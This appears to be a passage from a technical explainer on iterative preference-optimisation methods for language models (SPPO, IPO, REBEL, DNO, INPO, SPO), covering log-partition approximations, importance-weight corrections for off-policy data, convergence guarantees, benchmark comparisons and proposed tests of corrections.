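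The policy cannot meet all its targets, so it has to compromise. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the compromise for a method that replaces log Z with the average reward divided by τ. SPPO is the case in which the reward is the win rate and τ = 1/η. At the minimum of the loss, each log-ratio falls short of its target by an amount proportional to π_next(y)/π_t(y), so the responses that gain most fall furthest short. The paper proves that this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared change in each response's relative probability, so replacing log Z with the constant makes the update more conservative.

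If the responses come from another distribution μ, the same calculation gives a shortfall proportional to π_next(y)/μ(y). The sampling distribution then affects the result even when the win rates are right and the policy can represent any distribution. In the earlier example, A and B have win rates of 0.7 and 0.3. With η = 10, the exact update gives A a probability of 98 per cent. SPPO's loss gives A 94 per cent if the two responses appear equally often, 96 per cent if nine in ten are A and 93 per cent if nine in ten are B. Using the exact log Z would remove this dependence because the policy could then meet both targets.

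Estimating log Z from a few responses can be worse than using a constant. Suppose one response in 20 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, with τ = 0.05. The true log Z is 17, but 16 samples have a 44 per cent chance of containing no success, which would make the estimate zero. The true average reward divided by τ is 1, so estimating it as zero from the same samples gives an error of 1 rather than 17. When Xu, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, training was highly unstable with an estimated log Z but smooth with the average reward.

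### Targets that training cannot reach

With η = 1,000, a response with an estimated win rate of 90 per cent has a target log-ratio of +400. A 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a log-probability of −107. Its log-ratio cannot exceed +107, because its probability would be 1 at that value.

The policy stays so far from these targets that they hardly act as targets. The gradient for a response is proportional to the distance between its log-ratio and its target. If the log-ratio rises from 0 to 10, the distance falls from 400 to 390, and the push weakens by only 2.5 per cent. Training therefore comes close to maximising

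the average of (p(y≻π_t) − 1/2) × log π(y).

This is a weighted likelihood, with positive weights for responses that win more than half the time and negative weights for the rest. On its own, it has no finite optimum because the policy can keep lowering the probability of the losing responses, so the amount of training controls how far the policy moves. Wu and colleagues set a learning-rate schedule for 18 passes over the data, but in each round they carried forward the model from the first pass.

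The large step size also removes most of the difference between the SPPO and IPO losses. Suppose both responses in a pair have become less likely, with log-ratios of −10 and −20. Dividing by η = 1,000 gives a = −0.01 and b = −0.02, so SPPO's extra penalty, ½(a + b)², contributes only 0.00045 to a total loss of 0.49. SPPO therefore barely penalises such joint declines, although it is supposed to prevent them.

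The remaining difference is that SPPO uses estimated win rates instead of labels treated as certain. IPO in the form above gives each pair the same target, while SPPO gives little weight to responses with win rates near 50 per cent. This difference may explain more of SPPO's advantage than the reason Wu and colleagues give. Training IPO with the same η and targets based on the estimated win rates would test this explanation.

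### Correcting for responses from another model

Any response can enter the SPPO loss, because π and π_t can both score text that neither of them wrote. But the derivation contains three averages over π_t. If the responses come from μ, each average needs the importance weight w(y) = π_t(y)/μ(y):

- the loss is the average over μ of w(y) × the squared error for y
- the win rate p(y≻π_t) is the average over y′ from μ of w(y′) × p(y≻y′)
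- Z is the average over μ of w(y) × exp(η × p(y≻π_t)).

The weights stay fixed within a round, because they depend on π_t rather than on the policy in training.

Suppose a stronger model wrote five responses to a prompt, and raters prefer each response to any response below it in the table 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the best responses are the least likely under π_t relative to μ. The table gives target log-ratios for η = 1, with log Z estimated from the five responses.

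| Response | w(y) | Win rate, equal weights | Win rate against π_t | Target, uncorrected | Target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.2 | 82% | 88% | +0.29 | +0.36 |
| y₂ | 0.4 | 66% | 84% | +0.13 | +0.31 |
| y₃ | 0.8 | 50% | 74% | −0.03 | +0.22 |
| y₄ | 1.2 | 34% | 58% | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| y₅ | 2.4 | 18% | 29% | −0.35 | −0.23 |

The weights add up to 5, so dividing them by 5 gives each response's share of the opponent: 4, 8, 16, 24 and 48 per cent. The corrected win rate of y₄ is therefore 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.58. Without the correction, SPPO would make y₄ less likely because y₄ loses to the stronger model's better responses. But y₄ beats the policy's own responses more than half the time, so SPPO should make it more likely.

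The estimate of log Z needs weights even after the win rates are corrected. Without them, it would be 0.69 instead of 0.52, so every target would fall by 0.16 and the target for y₄ would be negative again.

Using η/2 avoids this estimate but creates another problem. When the responses come from π_t, the constant does not affect the average gradient at the start of a round, because equal pushes to raise the policy's own responses cancel on average, but they do not cancel for responses from μ. In the example, the corrected win rates have an unweighted average of 67 per cent, so the average target is +0.17. Unless the outer average is also weighted, part of the training teaches the policy to imitate μ.

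With η = 1,000, training stays far from its targets, so how often a response appears directly affects how much the policy changes. The outer weights therefore matter more than they would if training could meet every target exactly, and all three corrections are relevant to SPPO as Wu and colleagues use it.

Omitting the weights from the win rate has a lasting effect, because μ remains the opponent in every round. If a developer reuses a fixed dataset for T exact updates, the final policy is

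π₁(y) × exp(Tη × p(y≻μ)) / Z,

where π₁ is the starting policy. This is the offline IPO optimum with τ = 1/(Tη). More rounds only weaken the regularisation, and the policy never learns to beat its own later versions.

### Avoiding the weights

The five weights in the example have an effective sample size of 3.1, but the weights of real responses are usually far less even. Weights for single responses vary less than weights for pairs, but SPPO can use them only if a preference model compares each response with several others. If a dataset has just one label per pair, SPPO has to use that label in place of the win rate and weight each pair by the product of its two responses' weights.

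A simpler solution, given a preference model, is to have the current policy write a few responses and use the preference model to compare the other model's responses with them. This estimates p(y≻π_t) without importance weights. The policy's responses can also be used to estimate Z, although that estimate remains unstable when η is large. Only the outer average still needs weights. This approach requires generating some new responses in each round and a preference model that is reliable on responses from both models.

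*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) fits a model of win probabilities to an offline dataset by least squares, then trains two policies against each other using the fitted probabilities. Each update also pulls the policies towards π_ref. The opponent can change without new labels, but errors in the fitted model carry over into the game.

### The best and worst of five

SPPO's standard recipe already departs from sampling π_t, because it trains on only the best and worst of five responses. The middle three are used only as opponents.

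The selection also distorts the estimated win rates. Suppose raters always agree on a strict ranking. The best of five responses then beats the other four and ties with itself, so its estimated win rate is 90 per cent, whatever its true win rate. The worst always gets 10 per cent. A response that beats 60 per cent of the policy's output should have a target of 0.1η, but when selected it gets +0.4η as the best or −0.4η as the worst. It is the best of five about five times as often as the worst, so its average target when selected is 0.27η.

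Comparing the selected responses with a fresh sample from π_t would fix this. Weighting by the probability of selection would not, because the same five responses determine both the selection and the win rate. IPO has a more serious problem with such pairs, because its only information about each response is the label from comparing it with the other extreme.

### Three rounds against DPO and IPO

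Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, discarded the responses and used a third of the prompts in each round. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own.

| Model and method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
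|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Mistral, iterative DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Mistral, iterative IPO | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| Llama-3, SPPO | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% | 2,066 |

All three methods gained a similar amount in the first round, but only SPPO kept improving. IPO's responses grew from 1,693 characters after the first round to 2,760 after the third, while its win rate fell. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2-1.5B, iterative IPO also improved quickly at first and then fell behind as its responses lengthened.

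Wu and colleagues report a win rate of 25.45 per cent for IPO in their text, but its best result in their table is 23.78 per cent. SPPO's win rate is higher than both. Their text also gives DPO's best result as 26.39 per cent, which comes from a model by the company Snorkel. That model was trained with three rounds of iterative DPO using the same preference model, and its responses averaged 2,736 characters.

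When PairRM was the judge, IPO beat SPPO in the final round. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses. If so, IPO was better at maximising the preference signal it trained on, and SPPO did better when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge because it exploited that signal less. Exploiting the signal less is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that SPPO was closer to the equilibrium of the game defined by PairRM.

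The differences were smaller on other benchmarks. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in SPPO's first round and reached 7.59 after the third. With iterative DPO, it finished at 7.09. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, SPPO raised Mistral's score from 12.6 to 23.3. Mistral's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.7 to 66.4 with SPPO, but finished below 65 with either DPO or IPO.

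Precise win rates seem to matter little. Wu and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment using only the selected pair to estimate win rates, and the final result was 28.26 per cent instead of 28.53. With strict rankings, this change reduces the targets from ±0.4η to ±0.25η. If both sets of targets are far out of reach, the change mainly rescales the gradient, and the optimiser can largely cancel that rescaling.

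### When the preference model is wrong

SPPO updates its reference each round, so the policy can drift far from the original model. *RSPO* (2025) warns that a small preference model such as PairRM may be inaccurate on the responses the policy then produces, and proposes regularising towards the original model.

PairRM can also be wrong about responses from the current policy. In *S-SPPO*, which appeared in June 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that it often gives extreme win probabilities to responses with nearly the same meaning. Their method measures the similarity S of the two selected responses with a text-embedding model and replaces each estimated win rate p with

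1/2 + (1 − S) × (p − 1/2).

If p and S are both 0.9, the new value is 0.54. With η = 1,000, the target falls from 400 to 40. That is still hard to reach, so the main effect is to give the pair about a tenth of its usual influence. S-SPPO also adds a penalty when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar.

The results depend on which version of the GPT-4 Turbo judge scored the responses. The table compares length-controlled win rates after three rounds.

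| Model | Judge | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 28.53% | 30.84% |
| Mistral-7B | Newer | 34.90% | 36.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 38.77% | 40.95% |
| Llama-3-8B | Newer | 44.79% | 47.46% |

The gain is between 1.2 and 2.7 points. Comparing S-SPPO's highest figure, 47.46, with SPPO's original 38.77 would greatly exaggerate it. On Llama-3, SPPO's MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93 between the first and third rounds, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8. S-SPPO's scores rose from 8.03 to 8.22 and from 30.0 to 31.5. Changes this small on 500 Arena-Hard questions could be due to chance.

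Adjusting the win rates alone raised Llama-3's result with the newer judge from 44.79 to 46.16 per cent, and adding only the penalty on similar representations raised it to 45.20. The baseline is the model that Wu and colleagues released, not a new SPPO run, so other differences in training may contribute. The penalty's effect is especially uncertain because the penalty is at most 1 in the printed formula, while a target of 400 gives a squared error of 160,000 at the start of training.

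Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a preference model that adds a cyclic part to the difference between two scores. Their version of SPPO starts with the scores and brings in the cyclic part over later rounds. Its best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75 per cent, well above that of SPPO with either a Bradley–Terry model or an existing cyclic one. The comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule, so it does not show how much each contributed.

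## How do other iterative losses differ from IPO and SPPO?

Most iterative losses aim for the same kind of update as SPPO, in which each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the latest policy, π_t) and divides by the normalising constant Z. They differ in how they avoid calculating Z, which responses they train on, and whether their convergence proofs cover the policy a developer would deploy.

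### REBEL: regression on reward differences

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same update with a reward r(y) in place of the win rate. As in IPO, subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes Z. The loss is

[gap/η − (r(y) − r(y′))]²,

where the gap compares the policy with π_t instead of π_ref. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy π_t writes a response y to each prompt.
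2. A second response, y′, comes from π_t or from a fixed dataset.
3. A reward model scores both.
4. Training minimises the loss, which produces the next policy.

If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.7 and η = 2, REBEL's target gap is 1. IPO would use only the fact that y won. Pairing the best of several responses with the worst distorts IPO's target but not REBEL's, because REBEL's depends only on the two scores.

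For preferences that no reward can represent, Gao and colleagues describe a version of REBEL that draws a third response, y″, from π_t. A preference model compares y and y′ with y″, and the target gap becomes η × (p(y≻y″) − p(y′≻y″)), up to a constant factor. Averaged over y″, this is η times the difference between the win rates of y and y′ against π_t, so REBEL follows SPPO's update without replacing log Z with a constant. (The paper's formula for single labels compares y with y′ where it should use y″, which is probably a misprint.) The paper's experiments used only reward models, so they did not test this version.

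In a summarisation task, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO used the same reward models as REBEL, but only to determine which response in each pair was better. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points therefore suggests that the size of the reward difference is useful, although REBEL also moved slightly further from the reference policy.

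Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9 per cent to 44.9 per cent after DPO, and to 48.3 per cent after one round of REBEL on the same pairs. Two more rounds of REBEL raised the win rate to 49.7 per cent, but the model's Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 to 30.0, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

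### Direct Nash Optimization: cross-entropy on win-rate gaps

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), replace the squared error with the cross-entropy between two probabilities. With v(y) for the win rate of y against π_t, the loss is

−z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ), with z = σ(v(y) − v(y′)) and ẑ = σ(gap/η).

In one round, the developer estimates the win rates against π_t, draws pairs from any chosen distributions and minimises this loss. The minimum is at ẑ = z, where the gap is η times the difference in win rates. This is also the target of REBEL's win-rate version, so the two losses differ only in how they penalise errors. (Rosset and colleagues write 1/η for the step size.)

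Accurate win rates are expensive, so the experiments used a simpler procedure:

1. The policy π_t writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4-Turbo scores all six on a six-point scale.
3. Each training pair combines a response that scored 5 or 6 with one that scored at least two points lower, or one point lower if the policy wrote the better response.
4. Training minimises the DPO loss, with π_t as the reference policy.

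The practical loss is iterative DPO with carefully chosen pairs. It treats every label as certain, whereas the label z in the exact loss never exceeds σ(1), about 73 per cent, because win rates differ by at most 1. The exact loss therefore has a finite target gap, but the practical loss keeps widening the gap for as long as training continues. Rosset and colleagues discard pairs with small margins to make the approximation closer.

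They suggest that well-designed iterative DPO could still approach the equilibrium, and a short calculation partly supports this. Suppose both responses are drawn independently from π_t, raters label every pair, and π_t is the reference policy. DPO then leaves the policy unchanged when every response wins exactly half its comparisons against responses from π_t. This condition holds at any equilibrium of the unregularised game that gives every response some probability. Online DPO with a fixed reference generally does not leave such an equilibrium unchanged. But the practical procedure breaks these assumptions. It filters the pairs, and over three rounds more than half of the new pairs contained a response from GPT-4-Turbo, so the policy was learning partly to beat GPT-4-Turbo rather than itself.

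The DNO experiments started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model with a length-controlled win rate of 10.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of DNO on UltraFeedback prompts raised the win rate to 22.6 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for offline DPO. Six rounds with about ten times as many prompts raised it to 33.1 per cent.

### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization: labels and two reference policies

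Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), keep a permanent pull towards π_ref. Their update is the mirror-descent step given earlier for the regularised game, and they turn it into a loss in the same way as IPO. Let d be the log-probability of y_w minus that of y_l under the policy, and let d_t and d_ref be the same quantity under π_t and π_ref. The loss is

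[d − (1 − ητ) × d_t − ητ × d_ref − η/2]².

In each round, π_t generates two responses to each prompt, a preference model picks the better one (y_w) over the other (y_l), and training minimises this loss. Suppose y_l leads by 6 in log-probability under π_ref and by 3 under π_t, with τ = 0.1 and η = 2. The weighted lead is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Subtracting η/2 = 1 gives a target lead of 2.6, which is below the current lead of 3, so this round moves the pair slightly in favour of y_w.

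INPO is therefore IPO with a mixture of π_t and π_ref as its reference policy. Setting ητ = 1 gives online IPO with the loss fully minimised in each round, and setting τ = 0 gives iterative IPO, which Wu and colleagues compared with SPPO.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model based on Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using the same 8-billion-parameter preference model for every method in the table.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
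|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, τ = 0 | 41.6% | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO clearly did best, but the permanent pull towards π_ref added only about one point on the first two benchmarks. Handling cyclic preferences cannot explain most of the gain either, because INPO still beat iterative DPO when the pairs were chosen by a Bradley–Terry reward model, which cannot represent cycles. The AlpacaEval scores in that comparison were 37.6 per cent for INPO and 28.3 per cent for iterative DPO.

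The result for τ = 0 also conflicts with earlier evidence. That row uses the same loss as iterative IPO, which finished at 20.06 per cent in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, well below SPPO. The two experiments used different starting models and preference models, and these differences may matter more than the choice between the SPPO and IPO losses.

The procedure also departs from the theory. Each training pair consists of the best and worst of eight responses, chosen by a tournament with 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every response with every other. This reduces labelling, but the labels no longer average to win rates against π_t.

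### SPO is not SPPO

Two methods are named Self-Play Preference Optimization. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced one, abbreviated SPO. Wu and colleagues developed the other independently and abbreviated it SPPO to distinguish it from SPO.

SPO defines rewards for reinforcement learning rather than a new loss. In each round, the policy produces a sequence of actions, and a preference function compares it with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. The share of comparisons that the new sequence wins is its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy, and the new sequence replaces the oldest in the queue. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models. A language model would have to write several responses to each prompt instead of using a queue, because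 responses to different prompts are not comparable.

In the single-turn case, the idealised version of SPO makes the same update as SPPO. Swamy and colleagues also explain why one policy is enough to solve a two-player game. If two copies of the same algorithm start from the same policy, they receive identical feedback because the game is symmetric, so they make identical updates.

In the table, T is the number of rounds, and "fitting error" means that the bound also grows with the error in each round's regression.

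| Method | Loss | Sampler | Opponent | Treatment of Z | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO | Squared error, labels | μ | μ | Cancels | Unique optimum with full coverage |
| SPPO | Squared error for each response | π_t | π_t | Replaces log Z with η/2 | Average policy, 1/√T |
| REBEL, rewards | Squared error, reward differences | π_t, optionally with a dataset | None | Cancels | Best policy of all rounds, 1/√T plus fitting error |
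| REBEL, win rates | Squared error, win-rate differences | π_t, optionally with a dataset | π_t | Cancels | Average policy, 1/√T plus fitting error |
| DNO, exact | Cross-entropy, win-rate differences | Any with good coverage | π_t | Cancels | Average policy, plus fitting error |
| DNO, practical | DPO loss | π_t and GPT-4-Turbo | Mixture of both | Cancels | None |
| INPO | Squared error, labels | π_t | π_t | Cancels | Average policy, 1/√T; last policy, 1/T |
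| SPO | Reinforcement learning objective | π_t | π_t, or a queue of recent behaviour | Not needed | Average policy, 1/√T |

The rates are not directly comparable because they bound different quantities. The 1/√T rate bounds how much a rival could gain against the average policies in the preference game, while INPO's 1/T rate bounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy.

### Why average policies are awkward

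Using an average policy means storing the model from every round, because averaging the models' parameters would not give the same distribution of responses. In the earlier SPPO example, storing an 8-billion-parameter model for each of the 40,000 rounds would take 640 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Rosset and colleagues call deploying the average policy unrealistic. Like Swamy and colleagues, they keep the policy that does best on validation data, but the guarantee for the average policy does not cover that policy. They also note that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. This is reassuring when preferences have a clear order, but when preferences are cyclic, every policy can beat its predecessor while training repeatedly returns to similar policies.

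Swamy and colleagues observed this behaviour when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with cyclic preferences over the direction in which it ended up. The robot's final position under the current policy kept moving around a circle as training continued, but the average of the policies over training covered all directions, as the theory predicts.

### Making the last policy converge

Regularisation, optimistic updates and extragradient updates can all stop this circling. Regularisation pulls the policy back towards π_ref in every round. An optimistic update extrapolates from the latest change in win rates. An extragradient update takes a trial step from π_t, measures win rates against the trial policy, then uses those win rates to update π_t.

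For the earlier cyclic example, the next table shows how much a small deviation from the uniform equilibrium grows or shrinks per round in the long run under each update.

| Update | η = 1 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no regularisation | +3% | +22% |
| Optimistic, no regularisation | −3% | +27% |
| Extragradient, no regularisation | −3% | −13% |
| Plain, τ = 0.1 | −7% | −2% |
| Extragradient, τ = 0.1 | −13% | −47% |

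An extragradient round needs two batches of responses and labels, so at η = 1 it is no more efficient than plain regularised updates. Its advantage is that it tolerates larger steps.

INPO relies on regularisation and a step size that shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t. In this example, the step size falls below the stability limit of about 3.2 from round 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy is at most

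32C² / (τ² × (T + 1)),

where C is the larger of 1 and τ times the largest log-ratio, ignoring its sign. At τ = 0.1, even if no log-ratio exceeds 10, this bound falls below 0.01 only after about 320,000 rounds. The experiments ran for three, so the theorem says little about the trained models.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves linear convergence for the regularised game, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round. At 7 per cent per round, every tenfold reduction takes about 32 rounds, whereas under a 1/T bound, each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many rounds in total. EGPO also avoids solving a separate optimisation problem to completion inside each round, and it outperformed the baselines in the paper's experiments. However, the proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable probability, which is not true of a neural network.

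*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead analyses policies whose probabilities depend on shared parameters. It proves that the last policy converges with high probability under self-play policy gradient, which is equivalent to online IPO. It also finds that this method may be unstable, and proposes Nash Prox as a remedy. Nash Prox runs the self-play updates inside a proximal-point method, which penalises moving away from a temporary anchor policy and moves the anchor from time to time. The paper proves last-policy convergence for Nash Prox too, and applies a practical version to language models.

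COMAL and the optimistic update of Chen, Zhou and Du also make the last policy converge in the unregularised game, under the condition given earlier.

Convergence proofs that assume exact win rates don't address how to find good responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning with standard iterative methods can become exponentially harder as 1/τ grows. For scale, e^(1/τ) is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A policy that trains only on its own responses may rarely produce the ones it needs to learn about, so the paper adds deliberate exploration. One version, which assumes extra computational tools, keeps the total shortfall over T rounds to the order of log T. A simpler version is meant for language models.

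### What happens if a developer reuses old responses?

All these losses can be evaluated on responses that π_t did not generate, but they need different corrections. Here μ is the distribution that generated the old responses.

| Method | What changes without a correction | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, fixed reward | How much each error counts | None for the target |
| REBEL with win rates, exact DNO | The opponent, if old responses serve as opponents | π_t(y″)/μ(y″), on the opponent only |
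| DNO, practical | Which comparisons dominate the DPO loss | π_t/μ for both responses |
| INPO | The opponent, through the labels | π_t/μ for both responses |
| SPO | The opponent in the win rates | π_t/μ for the opponent, plus any correction the reinforcement learning algorithm needs |

In the cyclic example, let π_t and π_ref be uniform, let η = 10, and let μ give a, b and c probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct update leaves the policy uniform, but if every response comes from μ, both INPO and REBEL's win-rate version put 94 per cent of the probability on c. REBEL needs weights only for y″, while INPO needs them for both responses in the pair, so INPO's effective sample size is much smaller. REBEL can also avoid weights by comparing old pairs with a fresh y″ from π_t, but this requires new queries to the preference model.

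For practical DNO, the weights in the table correct only for the model that generated the responses. They cannot correct for the selection of pairs with large margins.

Old responses can still cause problems when the loss has the correct target. REBEL's bound contains the term √(Cε), where ε is the regression error on the training pairs and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies y′. If y does not come from π_t either, the bound gains another factor, the largest ratio of a response's probability under π_t to its probability under the distribution that supplies y. Both ratios can be very large for whole responses, so the error can be small on old pairs but large on responses that the comparison policy or π_t is likely to produce.

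Rosset and colleagues reused old pairs without weights. Each round included up to 30 per cent of the previous round's pairs and 15 per cent of those from the round before that, to stop the policy from returning to earlier mistakes. They did not test the effect of this reuse separately, but they tried a more extreme version in which they pooled all the pairs after three rounds of DNO, shuffled them and trained the original model on them once. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.6 per cent, compared with 22.6 for ordinary DNO, though its MT-Bench score was higher (7.70 against 7.48). The lower win rate suggests that the order of the data matters, but pooled training also omitted the updates to the reference policy between rounds, so the mismatch between the pairs and the policy may account for only part of the decline.

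## How can one test whether a correction helps a given method?

A benchmark score can rise after reweighting even if the weights did not correct for the sampling distribution. The weights may have made the updates smaller or favoured a response length that the judge scores higher, or the run may have had a lucky random seed. It is more informative to test what the theory predicts for each loss, because exact weights should affect each loss differently.

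### Predictions for each loss

The table includes KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a widely used loss that needs only single responses labelled good or bad.

| Loss | What exact weights should change | What they should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Which errors count, if the policy cannot fit every pair | The ideal optimum, if the Bradley–Terry model holds |
| IPO | The opponent | The ideal optimum, if the margins above 50 per cent are additive |
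| SPPO | The estimated win rates, and the compromise caused by replacing log Z with η/2 | The win rates, if the developer already measures them against fresh responses from the policy |
| KTO | How much each response counts | The opponent, if each response has its own weight |

The KTO row assumes the labels come from pairs, with each winner labelled good and each loser bad. The share of good labels for a response is then its win rate against μ. If good and bad labels count equally, KTO raises a response's probability when this share is above one half and lowers it when the share is below. Separate weights change the size of this effect for each response, but not its direction.

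Zhou and colleagues balance such losses by giving good and bad labels the same total weight in each batch, which can change whether the loss raises or lowers a response's probability. If bad responses hold 60 per cent of the weight before balancing, KTO with balancing raises the probability of any response that wins more than 40 per cent of its comparisons.

### A small problem with a known answer

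The quickest test uses a few responses and exact averages, and takes seconds on a laptop. Suppose responses a, b and c have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and μ produces them 10, 10 and 80 per cent of the time. The reference policy and the target distribution are both uniform, with τ = 0.1 for DPO and IPO and η = 10 for one round of SPPO. The next table gives the gap between a and b that minimises each loss.

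| Loss | Equal weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10 | 10 |
| IPO | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| SPPO | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Sampling from the uniform target should give the same gaps as reweighting with the exact weights. If it does not, the code has an error. One can also test the SPPO correction in parts. Correcting only the win rates already gives a gap of 1.2, while reweighting only the squared errors leaves it at 0.5.

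KTO fails the comparison with fresh samples. Response b wins 66 per cent of its comparisons against μ but 50 per cent against the uniform target, so after the correction KTO should no longer raise b's probability. Weighting each label by the product of both responses' weights achieves this, but weighting each response separately does not, because b's labels still come from comparisons with μ.

DPO might also stay the same throughout a test because the weights have no effect at all. One can check for this with the limited policy of Gopalan and colleagues, where weighting to a uniform target should raise the average score from 1.85 to 2.17.

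Nguyen and colleagues used a similar problem with four responses, whose reference probabilities are 50, 10, 10 and 30 per cent and whose rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. As τ falls from 1 to 0.05, the optimal probability of the best response rises from 18 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent, so lowering τ moves the optimal policy away from the data by a known amount. They compared only the gradients of two penalties at each τ. A fuller test would train a policy with the weighted loss and compare it with the known optimum.

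Once the exact version works, the same problem can show how variance affects the result. In the three-response example, 1,000 weighted pairs are about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones. Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 random pairs shows how much data the weighted loss needs before it comes closer to the right answer than the unweighted loss.

### Checking whether the opponent moved

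IPO allows a stricter test. Exact weights change its opponent from μ to the target distribution ν, so the weighted policy should score higher than the unweighted one against ν, and lower against μ.

The cyclic example, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, shows the expected pattern. Here μ produces a with probability 0.8, ν is uniform and τ = 0.1. Each entry is a win rate minus τ times the KL divergence.

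| Policy | Against μ | Against ν |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| IPO, exact weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A better learning rate would tend to improve the policy against both opponents. Here the policy got worse against one and better against the other, which is good evidence that the weights changed the opponent.

### A language model with a known sampling distribution

The next test uses a real language model but keeps μ under the developer's control. In a useful template from Ackermann and colleagues, the starting model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses at a temperature of 1, and a large reward model labelled them. At that temperature, the model's ordinary token probabilities give the denominator of each weight. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues generated some of their data at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p sampling, which removes the least likely tokens, so no weight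 could recover the responses that the sampler had ruled out.

Ackermann and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring response as the winner. No finite Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such certain preferences, so these labels cannot test the prediction that DPO's optimum stays the same. Drawing the winner at random, with probability σ(score difference), avoids this problem.

For IPO, the test should include cyclic preferences, because a single reward model ranks responses in the same order whichever opponent they are compared with. A developer can create cycles by picking one of three reward models at random for each label. If the models rank three responses a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two-thirds of the time.

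The developer can vary the distance between μ and the policy by sampling from a weighted sum of the starting policy's logits and another model's, with weights of 100 and 0 per cent, then 75 and 25, and so on. The probability of every sampled token is still known. Short responses are best because the effective sample size falls as responses get longer. If the log-ratio per token has a standard deviation of 0.1, responses of 50 tokens leave an effective sample size of 37 per cent of the pairs, and a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves 2 per cent. The benefit of a true correction should therefore be zero when μ equals the target, grow with distance, and shrink again once a few pairs dominate.

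A source model that is further from the policy may also write better, worse or more varied responses, so the effect of distance is easy to confuse with that of quality. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun and colleagues separated these effects by training Zephyr-7B on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model far from Zephyr. They concluded that distribution shift is not the only factor in how well training works, and may not be the main one. A test of a correction could use two source models with similar average scores but different distances from the policy. Discarding responses to make the averages match would change the sampling distribution and make the correction's weights wrong.

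### Ordinary mixed-source data

The test that takes the most compute is to train models on a public dataset such as UltraFeedback and score them on standard benchmarks. Here μ is an unknown mixture, so the developer can test only approximate weights such as WPO's. This test shows whether a method is useful in practice but gives little evidence about why.

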